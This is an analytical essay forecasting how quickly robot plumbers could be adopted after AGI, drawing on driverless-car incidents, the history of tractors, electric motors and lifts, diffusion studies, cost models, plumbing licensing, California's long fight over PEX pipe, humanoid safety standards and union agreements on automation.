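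California has put narrower restrictions on Waymo, whose problems have been less serious. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred its cars from freeways but not from city streets. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides in every market. This was its second such pause this year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

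Three cars making the same mistake illustrates a risk that is greater with robots than with human workers. Thousands of robots running the same program could share a fault, whereas a careless plumber endangers only his or her own customers. Regulators therefore have reason to stop a whole fleet after a few failures. But a correction can reach the whole fleet too.

### Sidewalk robots

Starship's delivery robots help separate safety from the other causes of slow adoption. They are wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour, so their mistakes are rarely dangerous. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed why these robots had spread slowly. Lee had seen them at George Mason University six years earlier and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still uncommon.

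Lee couldn't say exactly why. He didn't think they needed a major technical breakthrough, at least in hardware. He suspected a combination of the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, the human labour needed to maintain them, and low profit margins.

That is one journalist's guess, but simple arithmetic shows why it's plausible. If a robot makes ten deliveries a day at $3 each and a technician costs $30 an hour, one hour of the technician's time a day uses up all the revenue. A robot plumber that did four jobs a day at $150 each would earn $600, so it could need several hours of human help a day and still make money. Starship is therefore a better guide to cheap services than to plumbing. AGI would help Starship mainly by making repairs cheaper, once other robots could do them.

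### What AGI would shorten

Waymo spent most of its time on software, the part of the work that AGI should shorten most. Driverless cars struggle with rare situations partly because they have seen few examples, but a person who has never seen a police officer slow traffic on a freeway can usually work out what is happening. Cotra thinks limited cognitive ability was the main bottleneck for driverless cars, as for humanoids, and expects future AI to work out unfamiliar tasks for itself. If so, engineers wouldn't have to find and fix every exception separately.

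Waymo's use of remote staff supports this argument. When a car can't resolve a situation, a remote worker can suggest what to do, though the car still does the driving. Hubbard counts about 162,000 stops for such help in California in the third quarter, or four per 100 rides. AGI could replace these workers, and a robot could get help from it at any time, but AGI would help less with mistakes the robot doesn't detect.

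Plumbing also gives a slow but intelligent controller more time to think than driving does. A car at 65 miles an hour covers nearly 30 metres every second. A robot plumber can usually shut off the water, look at the pipe and take a minute to plan before cutting it.

Proving safety is harder to speed up. Examiners can license a human driver after a short test because they know roughly how people drive and what mistakes they make. A new kind of AI could be very capable and still have an unfamiliar weakness. It could find many of its own faults in simulation and choose the most informative trials, but regulators and insurers would probably still want results from real operation. An update could also introduce new faults, so they would have to decide how much of the safety record from before the update still counted.

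There is a strong case for waiting to see whether robots avoid the worst failures, but that needn't take another 18 years. Most of Waymo's early delay was spent improving the software, and its current fleet can gather in a month evidence that would once have taken decades. If AGI made robots competent from the start, and a company could put thousands of them to work under supervision, proving them safe might take months for common accidents and a few years for rare ones. Adapting to new cities should also get faster. AGI would do less to speed up permit decisions, and a failure like Cruise's could still set a company back by years.

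### A crash, a flood and a gas leak

How much proof people demand depends on how much harm a failure does. Waymo's rides in California average 4.25 miles, and human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash per 1.1 million rides of that length. Most plumbing mistakes do far less harm. Suppose a flood costs $20,000 to repair. If a robot floods one house in 1,000 jobs, flood insurance has to cost at least $20 a job, which customers might accept if the robot is cheap. If it floods one in 100, the insurance costs at least $200 a job, which would probably ruin the business.

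Showing that the flood rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 jobs without a flood. Ten robots doing four jobs a day each would finish in 75 days. They could reduce the risk by closing the stop valve before starting and leaving it closed if they got stuck. The household would then have no water until a human plumber came, but the floor would stay dry. Driverless cars have no equally dependable way to stop safely, as the Cruise car's attempt to pull over showed.

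Some plumbing failures take longer to appear than a crash. A badly made joint can pass its pressure test and then drip inside a wall for months before anyone sees a stain. Using more robots wouldn't make the joints age faster, just as it wouldn't make bearings wear out faster. Insurers might therefore charge more until the first robots' work had lasted a year or two.

Gas work is much closer to driving, because a leak can kill the household and the neighbours. If regulators wanted evidence that robots caused fewer than one fatal explosion in ten million gas jobs, they would need 30 million jobs without a fatal explosion. A thousand robots each doing four jobs a day would take more than 20 years to reach that number, while 100,000 robots would take 75 days. A company would be sensible to start with taps and toilets and leave gas to human plumbers. Gas work could therefore delay the point at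 which robots do 95% of plumbing hours without delaying their first paid job.

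## How quickly machines have replaced workers and animals

When robots are reliable enough to sell, plumbing firms and households will still have to choose them over people. Earlier machines give some idea of how long that takes. The table gives two starting dates for each machine because the first version on sale could often do only part of the job.

| Case | First working version | Version able to do most of the job | Half of the work |
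|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors on American farms | 1902 | 1924 | about 1934 |
| Electric motors in American factories | 1880s | early 1900s | about 1919 |
| Automatic lifts in America | 1890s | 1950 | probably early 1960s |
| Industrial robots worldwide | 1961 | not yet | not yet |

The three machines that came to do half of the work took roughly 30 to 70 years to get to that point from their first version, and about 10 to 20 years from the version that could do most of the job. The shorter interval is the better guide to adoption, because people can't hire robot plumbers until the robots can do plumbing. But people can judge the dates in the middle column only with hindsight.

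### Tractors and horses

According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, companies sold the first petrol tractors in 1902. These tractors weighed 9 to 14 tonnes and were good at ploughing, which took about 60% of the power needed to grow wheat. They were useless for weeding between rows of growing maize or cotton, so a farmer who bought one could sell a horse or two but had to keep the rest.

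Ford's much smaller Fordson followed in 1917, and in 1924 International Harvester introduced the Farmall, which had enough ground clearance to work among growing crops. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power available on American farms in 1920, 40% in 1930, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. If the share rose steadily between those dates, it passed 50% in about 1934 and took about 24 more years to reach 95%, in about 1958.

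The date is much later if we measure the share of farms with a tractor, which was only 47% in 1950 and probably didn't pass half until 1951. The two dates are 17 years apart because large farms bought tractors first, and one tractor could replace several horses. By the 1954 farm census, tractors outnumbered horses and mules, at about 4.7 million to 4.1 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026). A forecast for plumbing also needs to specify its measure, because robots could do half of all plumbing hours while most plumbing firms still had none.

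Many farmers used both tractors and animals for years. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with tractors also had horses or mules. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode attribute this overlap largely to the technical limits of early tractors. Engineers removed those limits one at a time. Better air filters stopped dust from ruining engines within a year, and rubber tyres let farmers use tractors for haulage. An improvement to a product people were already buying could spread much faster than the product itself. Six years after the first manufacturer fitted rubber tyres, 95% of new American tractors had them.

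*Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, argues that farmers had good reason to adopt tractors slowly, though economists long thought they had been too slow. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so tractors saved more money when wages were high. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. In the paper's model, farmers can rent any machine and always choose the most profitable mix, with no ignorance, habit or shortage of credit to slow them down. Given the actual wages, prices and improvements in quality, the model reproduces the slow start and the later surge in tractor numbers.

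Wages can't be the whole explanation, because tractors' share of power rose by 25 percentage points in the 1930s, when wages were low. The better designs must have mattered a lot too. But the wage effect could still slow the spread of robot plumbers, since former office workers entering the trade could lower wages just as robots go on sale.

Horses also became cheaper to keep. Olmstead and Rhode point out that the spread of tractors affected the prices of horses and feed, which helps explain why earlier studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. A farmer who already owned a healthy horse had little reason to get rid of it. Olmstead and Rhode therefore treat the change as the replacement of equipment as it wears out, and find that farmers switched to tractors much sooner than the number of surviving horses suggests.

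### Motors, lifts and robot arms

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that this layout explains why electricity took so long to raise productivity. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, switch off the ones they weren't using and build lighter, single-storey plants, since the buildings no longer had to support shafts.

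Redesigning a factory around electric motors usually required a new building, and the old ones were still serviceable. Power also had to become cheaper, and a generation of engineers and managers had to learn how to design the new plants. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half by 1919, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station in New York.

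Lift operators remained common for decades after lifts could run without them. Push-button lifts were in use in the 1890s, mostly in houses and small blocks of flats, but busy office buildings kept their operators because somebody had to decide which lift should answer each call. In 1950 the manufacturer Otis installed a system in a Dallas office block that made these decisions automatically for a group of lifts. By the end of the decade most new lifts were automatic, and during the 1960s the number of American lift operators roughly halved.

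The delay was partly because passengers were nervous and partly because owners already had working lifts that would last for decades. Makers added emergency telephones and prominent stop buttons to reassure passengers. A strike in New York in September 1945 gave owners a reason to pay for automation, because it showed that a few thousand operators could keep office workers from reaching their desks.

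Industrial robots have been on sale for 65 years and still do only a small part of factory work. General Motors installed the first one in New Jersey in 1961 to lift hot metal castings out of a machine. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million in operation at the end of 2024. In 2023, there were 162 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide. Car plants have far more robots per employee because they repeat the same weld thousands of times.

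Binder attributes this to the cost of programming. Robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to specify every movement in advance. This was worthwhile for a weld on a popular car but impractical for a small workshop that made something different each week. AGI would remove more of the delay in this case than in the other three.

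### Averages across many technologies

Four cases are a small sample, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. An often-repeated figure of 47 years comes from a 2008 draft of the paper.

Comin and Hobijn infer adoption dates indirectly because records often begin long after a technology has arrived. In their model, use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then settles into a steadier trend. A country whose use is still rising steeply has probably adopted the technology recently, so they use the bend in the curve to estimate the starting date. In the draft, they estimated that the United States started using steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868 and Nigeria in 1959.

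The draft also shows how rough these estimates are. For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the estimated adoption date was impossible, falling more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn dropped those and a few imprecise estimates, leaving 836. The average delay was 47 years, but the median was only 35, because a few very long delays raised the average.

The bigger difficulty in applying the 45-year figure to plumbing is that it measures how long a country takes to start using a technology, not how long the technology takes to do half of the work. The figure also includes poor countries that adopted railways a century late. It is therefore more useful for estimating when robots might start doing plumbing in Nigeria than how long they would take to spread through Ohio.

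Newer technologies have arrived faster. The draft found that the delay fell by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn noted that this can't continue forever. A 2026 update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, dates personal computers to 1973 and puts their average delay at 14 years. If the delay kept falling from there by 4.3 years a decade, it would reach zero for anything invented after about 2005.

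Fink and colleagues studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years. They fitted a curve in which the delay shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later a technology is invented, so it never reaches zero. Extending that curve to a machine invented in 2030 gives a delay of seven or eight years.

That would be optimistic for a robot, because much of the recent speed-up comes from digital technologies:

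| Technology | Year of invention used | Average delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Electric cars took more than twice as long as mobile phones, though both date from 1973. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 1973 electric car was a General Motors prototype that nobody could buy. The two-year figure for 4G also overstates how quickly it spread, because the data count everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. Even so, solar panels and cars seem better comparisons for a robot plumber than the internet does.

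Other studies measure how fast a technology spreads once people start using it. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one in which 21 innovations took an average of 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use, and another in which most of 265 innovations took 15 to 30 years. On a logistic curve, going from 1% to 50% takes about 5% longer than going from 10% to 90%. At those speeds, robots would go from doing 1% of plumbing hours to 50% in 16 to 31 years.

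Hybrid maize spread much faster, going from 10% to 90% adoption in 4 to 12 years, depending on the region. Farmers buy seed every year, so they could try a little hybrid seed on one field without scrapping any equipment. A customer who hired a robot for one repair would take a similarly small risk.

### The machines that never spread

These averages leave out most failures. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries have widely adopted. An average of how long technologies took to do half of the work can't include those that never did, so the remaining cases make success look more certain than it was.

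By the 1870s engineers had built steam tractors that could move across a field under their own power and pull very heavy loads. But they weighed over 13 tonnes, sank into wet soil and sometimes exploded. White reports that fewer than 2,000 were built a year in the 1890s and about 4,000 a year in the following decade, while farmers added far more power by buying horses. Replacing the horse took a different kind of engine and nearly half a century, although someone who had seen a steam tractor plough a dry field in 1890 could reasonably have expected horses to disappear within 20 years.

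The first commercial robot plumbers could be similarly limited, working well in new apartment blocks but not in cramped cellars. The historical averages estimate how long adoption takes when the design turns out to be the right one, so they leave out the chance that the first design is a dead end. AGI should make it quicker to find the next one, though.

A list of well-known cases contains too many successes, but probably also too many slow ones among them, which is a bias in the opposite direction. Economists have written so much about tractors and electric motors because their slow adoption was a puzzle. Rubber tractor tyres spread in six years and attracted much less attention.

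### Alexander's diffusion gap

Alexander (2026) gives the most explicit recent forecast for office work in *My AI Opinions*, an 11 June post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines the diffusion gap as the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He declines to give a figure for 75% because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

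Alexander starts from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that partly because AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies selling it. *My AI Opinions* also argues that AI could organise its own adoption. A firm that bought computers needed technicians, security experts and special software, but AGI could do all of that work and even plan the training of human staff. He thinks regulation accounts for almost all of the chance that the gap exceeds ten years.

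The comparison with computers is loose. A computer on every desk, like a tractor on every farm, shows that people use the machine but not that it does half of the work. The 20 years given for computers may therefore underestimate the time needed to reach that point.

The ten-year figure also can't simply be applied to plumbing. Office workers already have the computers that AI would run on, while each robot plumber has to be built and sent to the job. An accountant can also check an AI's figures before sending them out, but a hole in the wrong pipe can't be undone. Finally, Alexander expects AI to prove itself first in jobs that need no official approval, which are much easier to find in offices than in plumbing.

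His estimate is more useful for only the adoption stage, which starts when capable robots are on sale at a reasonable price. By then, manufacturers would have solved the problems of design, reliability and production. But the buyers would still be households and small firms, which he wasn't considering.

### Robots as newly arrived labourers

Binder makes a stronger version of Alexander's point, arguing that AGI workers will spread more like skilled labourers arriving in a country than like cars or trains. A firm that hires an experienced plumber from abroad explains the job and provides a van, but doesn't redesign its business. Binder says the comparison is especially true of software, which leaves open how well it applies to robots.

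Superintelligent AI would address two of the historical causes of delay. Nobody would have to program each movement, a requirement that kept robot arms out of small workshops, and nobody would have to train a new profession to run the machines, as factories did for electricity. A robot that could work in existing houses would also avoid the long wait for new buildings. It would save a plumber's wage from its first day, whereas the first electric motors saved little because they only replaced a steam engine.

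The argument is weaker where a machine can do only part of the work. A newly arrived plumber can do nearly everything a local one can, but robots may not be able to work by feel behind a tiled shower. If they can't, firms will keep people for that work, just as farmers kept horses for weeding. AGI would know what needed doing, but robots would still need better hands to do it.

It also leaves out the price of hiring a human plumber instead. A trained plumber is in some ways like a horse that the farmer already owns, because the training is already paid for. Many plumbers would cut their prices before they left the trade, and AI-directed beginners could push prices down further. But if building sites competed for plumbers during an industrial boom, household plumbing would become expensive and households would switch to robots quickly. The adoption stage could easily be several years longer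 or shorter depending on which effect is larger.

The delay caused by customers' lack of trust is the hardest to estimate. A plumber who moves to a new city can spend a year building a reputation, and the next one to arrive has to build their own. Robots running the same software would share a reputation, so 10,000 good repairs in Leeds would help to sell the service in Bristol. After a slow start, robots should therefore spread faster than immigrant workers, unless a well-publicised failure, such as a flood, damages their shared reputation.

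The historical cases took 10 to 20 years. If several of those years went to redesign and retraining, robots might avoid them. Plumbing would perhaps take 5 to 15 years to go from the first affordable robot that can do most repairs to robots doing half of the work hours. The lower end assumes high wages for human plumbers and few frightening failures.

### Who would hire a robot plumber

Stokey (2018) reports that profitability and cost, compared with what firms in the industry already owned, explained most of the differences in how fast firms adopted 12 industrial innovations. Cost could slow the adoption of plumbing robots because most plumbing firms are small. American plumbing, heating and air-conditioning contractors have roughly ten employees on average, and many plumbers work alone. A $30,000 robot is a minor purchase for a company with 200 vans, but it could cost as much as everything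 a self-employed plumber owns.

A robot plumber would also take longer to pay for itself than a robot in a factory. Binder gets a six-week payback by assuming the robot works around the clock, for about 1,000 hours in total, at $30 an hour. But few households want a plumber at night. At 40 hours a week, the same robot would take 25 weeks to pay for itself, or about a year and a half if it worked at a third of human speed, before any running costs. That would still be a good investment, but a cautious buyer might wait to see whether next year's model was better.

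Small plumbing firms wouldn't have to buy a robot to use one. By 1940 about a quarter of American farms had neither a tractor nor a draught animal, and Olmstead and Rhode think many of these farms hired contractors who brought their own tractors. Robot makers could similarly rent out robots by the day, or bypass plumbing firms and sell repairs directly to households.

The early customers would probably be landlords, hotels and housing associations. In 1940, more than three-quarters of farms with sales of $6,000 to $9,999 had tractors, compared with 23% of all farms. A landlord with 5,000 flats built to a handful of designs has the same advantage of scale. The robot would work in the same few bathroom layouts repeatedly, and one manager could adopt it for all the flats.

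Homeowners would be slower to adopt robots. The median American home is more than 40 years old, and several owners may have altered its pipes. People who rode automatic lifts every day soon got used to them, but a household might need a plumber only once every year or two. Few people would therefore have seen a robot do the job before deciding whether to let one in.

The price would have to make up for that. Suppose a human visit costs $200. A robot visit costs $30 for travel, $20 for insurance against floods and three hours of the robot's time. If the robot fails, the customer pays for a human visit as well. The customer also wants a discount for accepting a machine. Writing *h* for the price of the human visit, *c* for the cost of the robot visit, *d* for the discount and *f* for the share of visits that fail, the robot is the better deal when

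*f* < 1 − (*c* + *d*)/*h*

The table shows the highest failure rate at which the robot still wins.

| Robot's cost per hour | No discount | $50 discount | $50 discount, human visit at $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 68% | 43% | 23% |
| $20 | 45% | 20% | never wins |
| $40 | 15% | never wins | never wins |

A cheap robot can fail often and still be worth trying if its failures are harmless. At $5 an hour, a robot that left 40% of repairs unfinished would be worth trying even for customers who wanted a discount for having a machine in the house. At $20 an hour, it would be worth trying only for customers who didn't mind the machine. If human plumbers cut their prices by a quarter, the $20 robot would not be worth trying for customers who wanted the discount, even if it never failed. If computing cost $230 an hour, as it did for the hardest robot tasks in late 2026, the robot would not be worth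 trying in any of these cases.

The discount would vary widely between calls. Someone refitting a bathroom can wait for a plumber they trust, and might want far more than $50 off to accept a robot. But if water were coming through the ceiling at 2 a.m. and no plumber were free until Thursday, the same person would probably pay extra for the robot.

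## Licences, building codes and labour agreements

Even if a household with a leak is happy to hire a robot, the company that sends the robot has to comply with the law. Most plumbing law regulates the business, the materials and the finished pipework, so robots may need less new legislation than one would expect.

### Who may do plumbing in California and England

In California, a business that contracts for plumbing work generally needs a C-36 licence from the Contractors State License Board. To get one, it needs a qualified person who has four years of experience and has passed exams in the trade and in law. The state doesn't license the business's individual plumbers. The qualified person has to supervise the work, but under the board's rules this can mean making the technical decisions or checking finished jobs. A licensed firm could therefore probably send a robot to a house alone,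 with a human plumber responsible for the result. Texas licenses individual plumbers, so a firm there would be more likely to need a change in the law before it could do this.

California also has two exemptions that could let robots start work early. A job costing less than $1,000 needs no licence if it requires no permit and the person doing it employs nobody to help. Owners may also work on their own homes, provided they aren't improving them for sale. An owner who rented a robot could argue that it was a tool, like a drain-cleaning machine. The board might reply that the rental company was the real contractor, especially if its software made all the decisions. The company would be taking a risk, because Californians who hire an unlicensed contractor can refuse to pay and can recover what they have already paid.

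Cities and counties issue the permits. Under the state's plumbing code, people can clear blockages and repair leaks without one, as long as they don't replace or rearrange pipes, valves or fixtures. On a strict reading, the leak behind the living-room wall needs a permit, because the plumber replaces a length of pipe. An inspector then checks the work, whether a person or a robot did it. This adds cost, but it also gives nervous customers an independent opinion of the robot's work.

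England has no general licence for plumbers. Water regulations set standards for fittings and workmanship, and some jobs require notice to the water company or the local council, but an unqualified person can legally charge to repair a tap. The rules for gas are much stricter. The Gas Safety (Installation and Use) Regulations 1998 require businesses that work on gas in homes to be on the Gas Safe Register, and the people who do the work to be competent. So a robot could do its first paid plumbing job in England under existing licensing law. The gas rules would probably have to change before robots could do 95% of plumbing hours, because many English plumbers also fit boilers.

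Ordinary liability law already covers much of the damage a robot might do. An English customer can claim against a firm that fails to use reasonable care and skill, and against the manufacturer of a defective product. California has held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1963, when its Supreme Court ruled for a man injured by a power tool. It is harder to say how the plumbing firm, the robot maker and the software company would divide the cost of a claim. California contractors must also post a $25,000 bond, but one bad flood could use up most of it, so a firm would want insurance as well. Insurers could keep robots out of homes by refusing to cover them, even if the law allowed them.

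### How plastic pipe won approval

Plumbing has already had a long fight over a labour-saving technology. PEX, or cross-linked polyethylene, is a flexible plastic pipe that plumbers can run through a house in continuous lengths. It is cheaper than copper and quicker to install.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commercial production begins in Europe, for underfloor heating | 1972 |
| First American technical standards | 1984 |
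| First acceptance in an American model plumbing code | 1993 |
| National Plumbing Code of Canada | 1995 |
| Uniform Plumbing Code, the model California uses | 2000 edition |
| California adopts that code but leaves out PEX | May 2002 |
| California's first statewide approval takes effect | August 2009 |
| California repeals it under a court order | July 2010 |
| California's final approval | August 2010 |

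The technical standards came quickly. According to the trade magazine *PHCPPros*, Tomas Lenman, an engineer at a Swedish pipe maker, came to the United States in 1982 to get PEX accepted. Makers of other pipes and some building officials were sceptical, but long-term test results from Sweden satisfied them, and the standards came out two years later. Model codes, which private bodies write for states and cities to adopt, took much longer. The model-code dates in the table come from Informed Infrastructure's *New Technical Document Describes Development of ASTM F876 and History of PEX* (2025), and the California dates come from the California Court of Appeal's *Plastic Pipe Assn. v. Cal. Bldg. Stds. Com* (2004) and from *Contractor*.

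California's dispute was already under way in 1993. According to *Regulation*, a Reason magazine report critical of the unions, the head of Los Angeles's building department told a PEX seller in July that the city would probably approve the pipe. A law firm representing the local pipe-fitting unions then wrote to him, arguing that approval might first require a study under the California Environmental Quality Act. He took this as a threat to sue, and a month later he turned the pipe down. He told the magazine that he didn't know whether the objection was about safety or jobs.

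The same law firm objected when the state proposed to allow PEX in 2001. It attached a letter from an environmental consultant, Thomas Reid, who warned that chemicals might leach from the pipe, that petrol additives and pesticides in the soil might seep in through its walls, and that it might fail early or help a fire spread. A firefighters' group also raised concerns about fire. The state's Building Standards Commission said it couldn't resolve these questions before the deadline for its three-yearly code, so it left PEX out.

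The manufacturers sued and won in 2003. The trial judge was impressed that 49 states had adopted code provisions allowing PEX and that Europeans had used it for decades, apparently without serious trouble. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in December 2004. It ruled that the state didn't have to show that PEX was unsafe, and that Reid's letter was enough to show that it might be and that the state lacked the information to decide.

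The caution had some basis. Polybutylene, an earlier plastic pipe from the same chemical family, reached North American homes in the 1970s, and by the 1980s some systems were failing early, according to the Plastics Pipe Institute (2023). But the state was slow to gather the missing information. *PEX Tubing Triumphs In California* (Faloon, 2009) reports that the environmental study began in October 2007, almost three years after the ruling, and took 14 months.

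Further lawsuits followed the study. Builder's *California's PEX Battle Continues* reports that opponents challenged it within weeks of its approval. PEX entered the state code in August 2009, but a court order forced the commission to remove it the next summer. A settlement ended the dispute. The commission approved it by seven votes to none on 16 August 2010 (Duchon, 2010, *State Ends Dispute Over Plastic Pipe*).

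*Contractor* listed the conditions of the settlement between the state, the industry and the pipe trades council. Plumbers had to put a protective sleeve around PEX in soil. In new buildings they had to flush the pipes, leave them full for at least a week and flush them again, and the contractor had to promise this in writing before getting a permit. Replacement pipework in existing buildings was exempt from the flushing rule. Regulators might approve robots on similar terms, requiring a licensed person to sign for each job and adding tests that they could later relax.

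### How much the dispute delayed PEX

California added PEX pipe to its code almost ten years after the model code that included it was published. But builders were already using the pipe in much of the state. About 180 cities and counties, roughly a third of the total, had approved it under a rule that let local officials accept alternative materials. Dick Church, head of the manufacturers' association, estimated that half of new houses in California had PEX before the recession.

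National figures suggest this was a high share. *Water Piping in the Home*, an article from the US housing department (HUD), gives PEX's share of plumbing in new single-family homes as 10% in 1997, 16% in 2002 and 63% in 2016. If the share rose steadily between the last two dates, it was about 33% in 2007. So if Church was even roughly right, California as a whole wasn't behind the rest of the country. His estimate may well be too high, since a manager at one PEX maker put the national share at 60% in 2010, when the HUD figures imply about 43%. Even so, the dispute seems to have delayed PEX by years in the strict cities and very little in the others.

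The figures also show that PEX spread slowly where it was legal. Builders had to learn to use it, and many switched only after copper prices rose sharply from 2004. Regulation therefore does not account for all of the time between 1984 and 2010.

An older plastic called CPVC was harder to get approved, because the state limited where local officials could allow it. California began an environmental study of CPVC in 1982, dropped it in the late 1980s and resumed it after a lawsuit. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *California Approves CPVC for Hot and Cold Potable Water Distribution* puts the process at nearly 25 years. Before the approval, plumbers could use CPVC only in low buildings where soil or water conditions ruined copper pipes. It still had 13% of the market, and the state expected its share to reach 32% once the restrictions ended. ENN's *California Builders Win Long Fight to Use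 Plastic Water Piping* adds that unions objected to the fumes from its glue, a risk to workers that PEX doesn't pose.

Robots would avoid one of the main obstacles that plastic pipe faced. California's building standards cover materials and their use, so a robot that joined approved pipe with approved fittings might need no change to the plumbing code. But unions would have more reason to fight robots than they had to fight PEX, because a robot could replace the plumber altogether, while PEX reduced the hours a plumber needed for each house.

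### Safety standards for robots that balance

The robot also has to be safe around people. Factories usually make a dangerous machine safe by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto a child or down the stairs. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed a new standard, it noted that its existing rules for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't address such robots.

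The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write it, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 and should take three years. That implies publication in about mid-2028. In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft. It will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out, and ISO excludes household robots, underground work and places where gas might explode from its scope.

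The standard closest to household plumbing is ISO 13482, for service robots. Revision of its 2014 edition began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The final draft was ready for approval by July 2025, but the new edition was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). The revision has therefore taken at least four years and ten months. If ISO 25785-1 took as long, it would arrive no earlier than May 2030.

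European law will change before either standard is likely to help much. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to the French safety institute INRS. Le Fil Robotique reports that none of the five relevant ISO texts had been published when a trade magazine reviewed them for buyers. Manufacturers can still sell robots without a finished standard, but they have to show in another way that the machines meet the law, which is slower and less certain.

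China has moved faster. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. The suggested top speed near people is half a metre a second, about half a strolling pace, which would hardly slow a plumbing repair. Under the performance requirements, a robot should succeed at least 90% of the time when it grasps a rigid object with one arm, and 85% when the object is soft or fragile. One drafter described these figures as a minimum, and a robot would need to do far better before a company sent it to cut pipes in someone's home.

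Companies are launching humanoid robots before the safety standards are finished. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes one that the American company Agility launched in September. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety fences within 18 months, well before the rules are ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about ten years behind driverless cars in the systems that let a fleet learn from its failures. Cass has an interest in that conclusion because iMerit sells services for training AI, but homes with children, pets and clutter are certainly harder for robots than warehouses.

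These standards seem unlikely to delay the first paid plumbing job by much, because companies already offer household humanoids without them. They matter more for the later milestones. Landlords and insurers will want a recognised test before they accept thousands of robots, and a serious accident could lead governments to make such a test compulsory.

### The dockworkers' contract

Unions can also limit automation by agreement with employers. In October 2024, dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas went on strike for three days, partly over automation. Members of their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that runs until 30 September 2030.

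The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and job protections. News reports said employers would also have to add a worker for each new semi-automated crane. Ports can therefore still buy machines that do most of the work, but they can't remove people completely.

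Automated container terminals have existed since at least 1993, when Rotterdam opened one, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have them too. The previous East Coast contract, from 2018, contained the same ban, so by 2030 the ban will have lasted 12 years, and the two sides could renew it again. It may have delayed automation by less than that, because automated terminals are expensive and don't always move containers faster, so some ports wouldn't have built one anyway.

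A similar agreement would have less effect on household plumbing. It would bind only the firms that signed it, and only about a tenth of American construction workers belong to unions, many of them on large commercial sites. A self-employed plumber who rented a robot would have no union to negotiate with. Unions could delay robots on big building projects for several years while homeowners remained free to hire them. To protect household work, unions would have to persuade legislators or licensing boards to restrict robots.

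### Turning these cases into an estimate

The length of a dispute isn't the delay it causes. If a standard takes five years to write but robots need those five years to become reliable, waiting for the standard adds nothing to the lag. Suppose approval starts in year *a* and takes *p* years, while robots would otherwise be ready for sale in year *r*. The extra delay is

max(0, *a* + *p* − *r*)

Suppose robots are ready in year 4 and regulators need five years to approve them. If regulators start in year 2, approval delays deployment by three years. If they start in year 0, the delay is one year. Starting a year earlier therefore saves as much time as shortening the process by a year. Before any robot is ready, regulators can decide what tests it will have to pass, who will be liable and whether a licensed plumber can supervise it remotely.

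The calculation also has to separate places that permit robots from places that forbid them. Take the earlier example in which robots do their first paid job in year 4, half of plumbing hours in year 10 and 95% in year 14. Suppose now that places with half of all plumbing hours add no delay, places with 30% add three years, and places with the remaining 20% add ten. If robots spread at the same speed everywhere once they are legal, the national dates become:

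| End event | No legal delay | With these delays |
|---|---|---|
| First paid job | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| Half of plumbing hours | Year 10 | Year 12 |
| 95% of plumbing hours | Year 14 | Between years 21 and 22 |

The average delay, weighted by plumbing hours, is 2.9 years, but none of the three dates moves by that amount. The date of the first job depends only on the most permissive place. The date when robots do 95% of the work depends almost entirely on the strictest places, because robots can't reach that share while places with a fifth of the work still keep them out.

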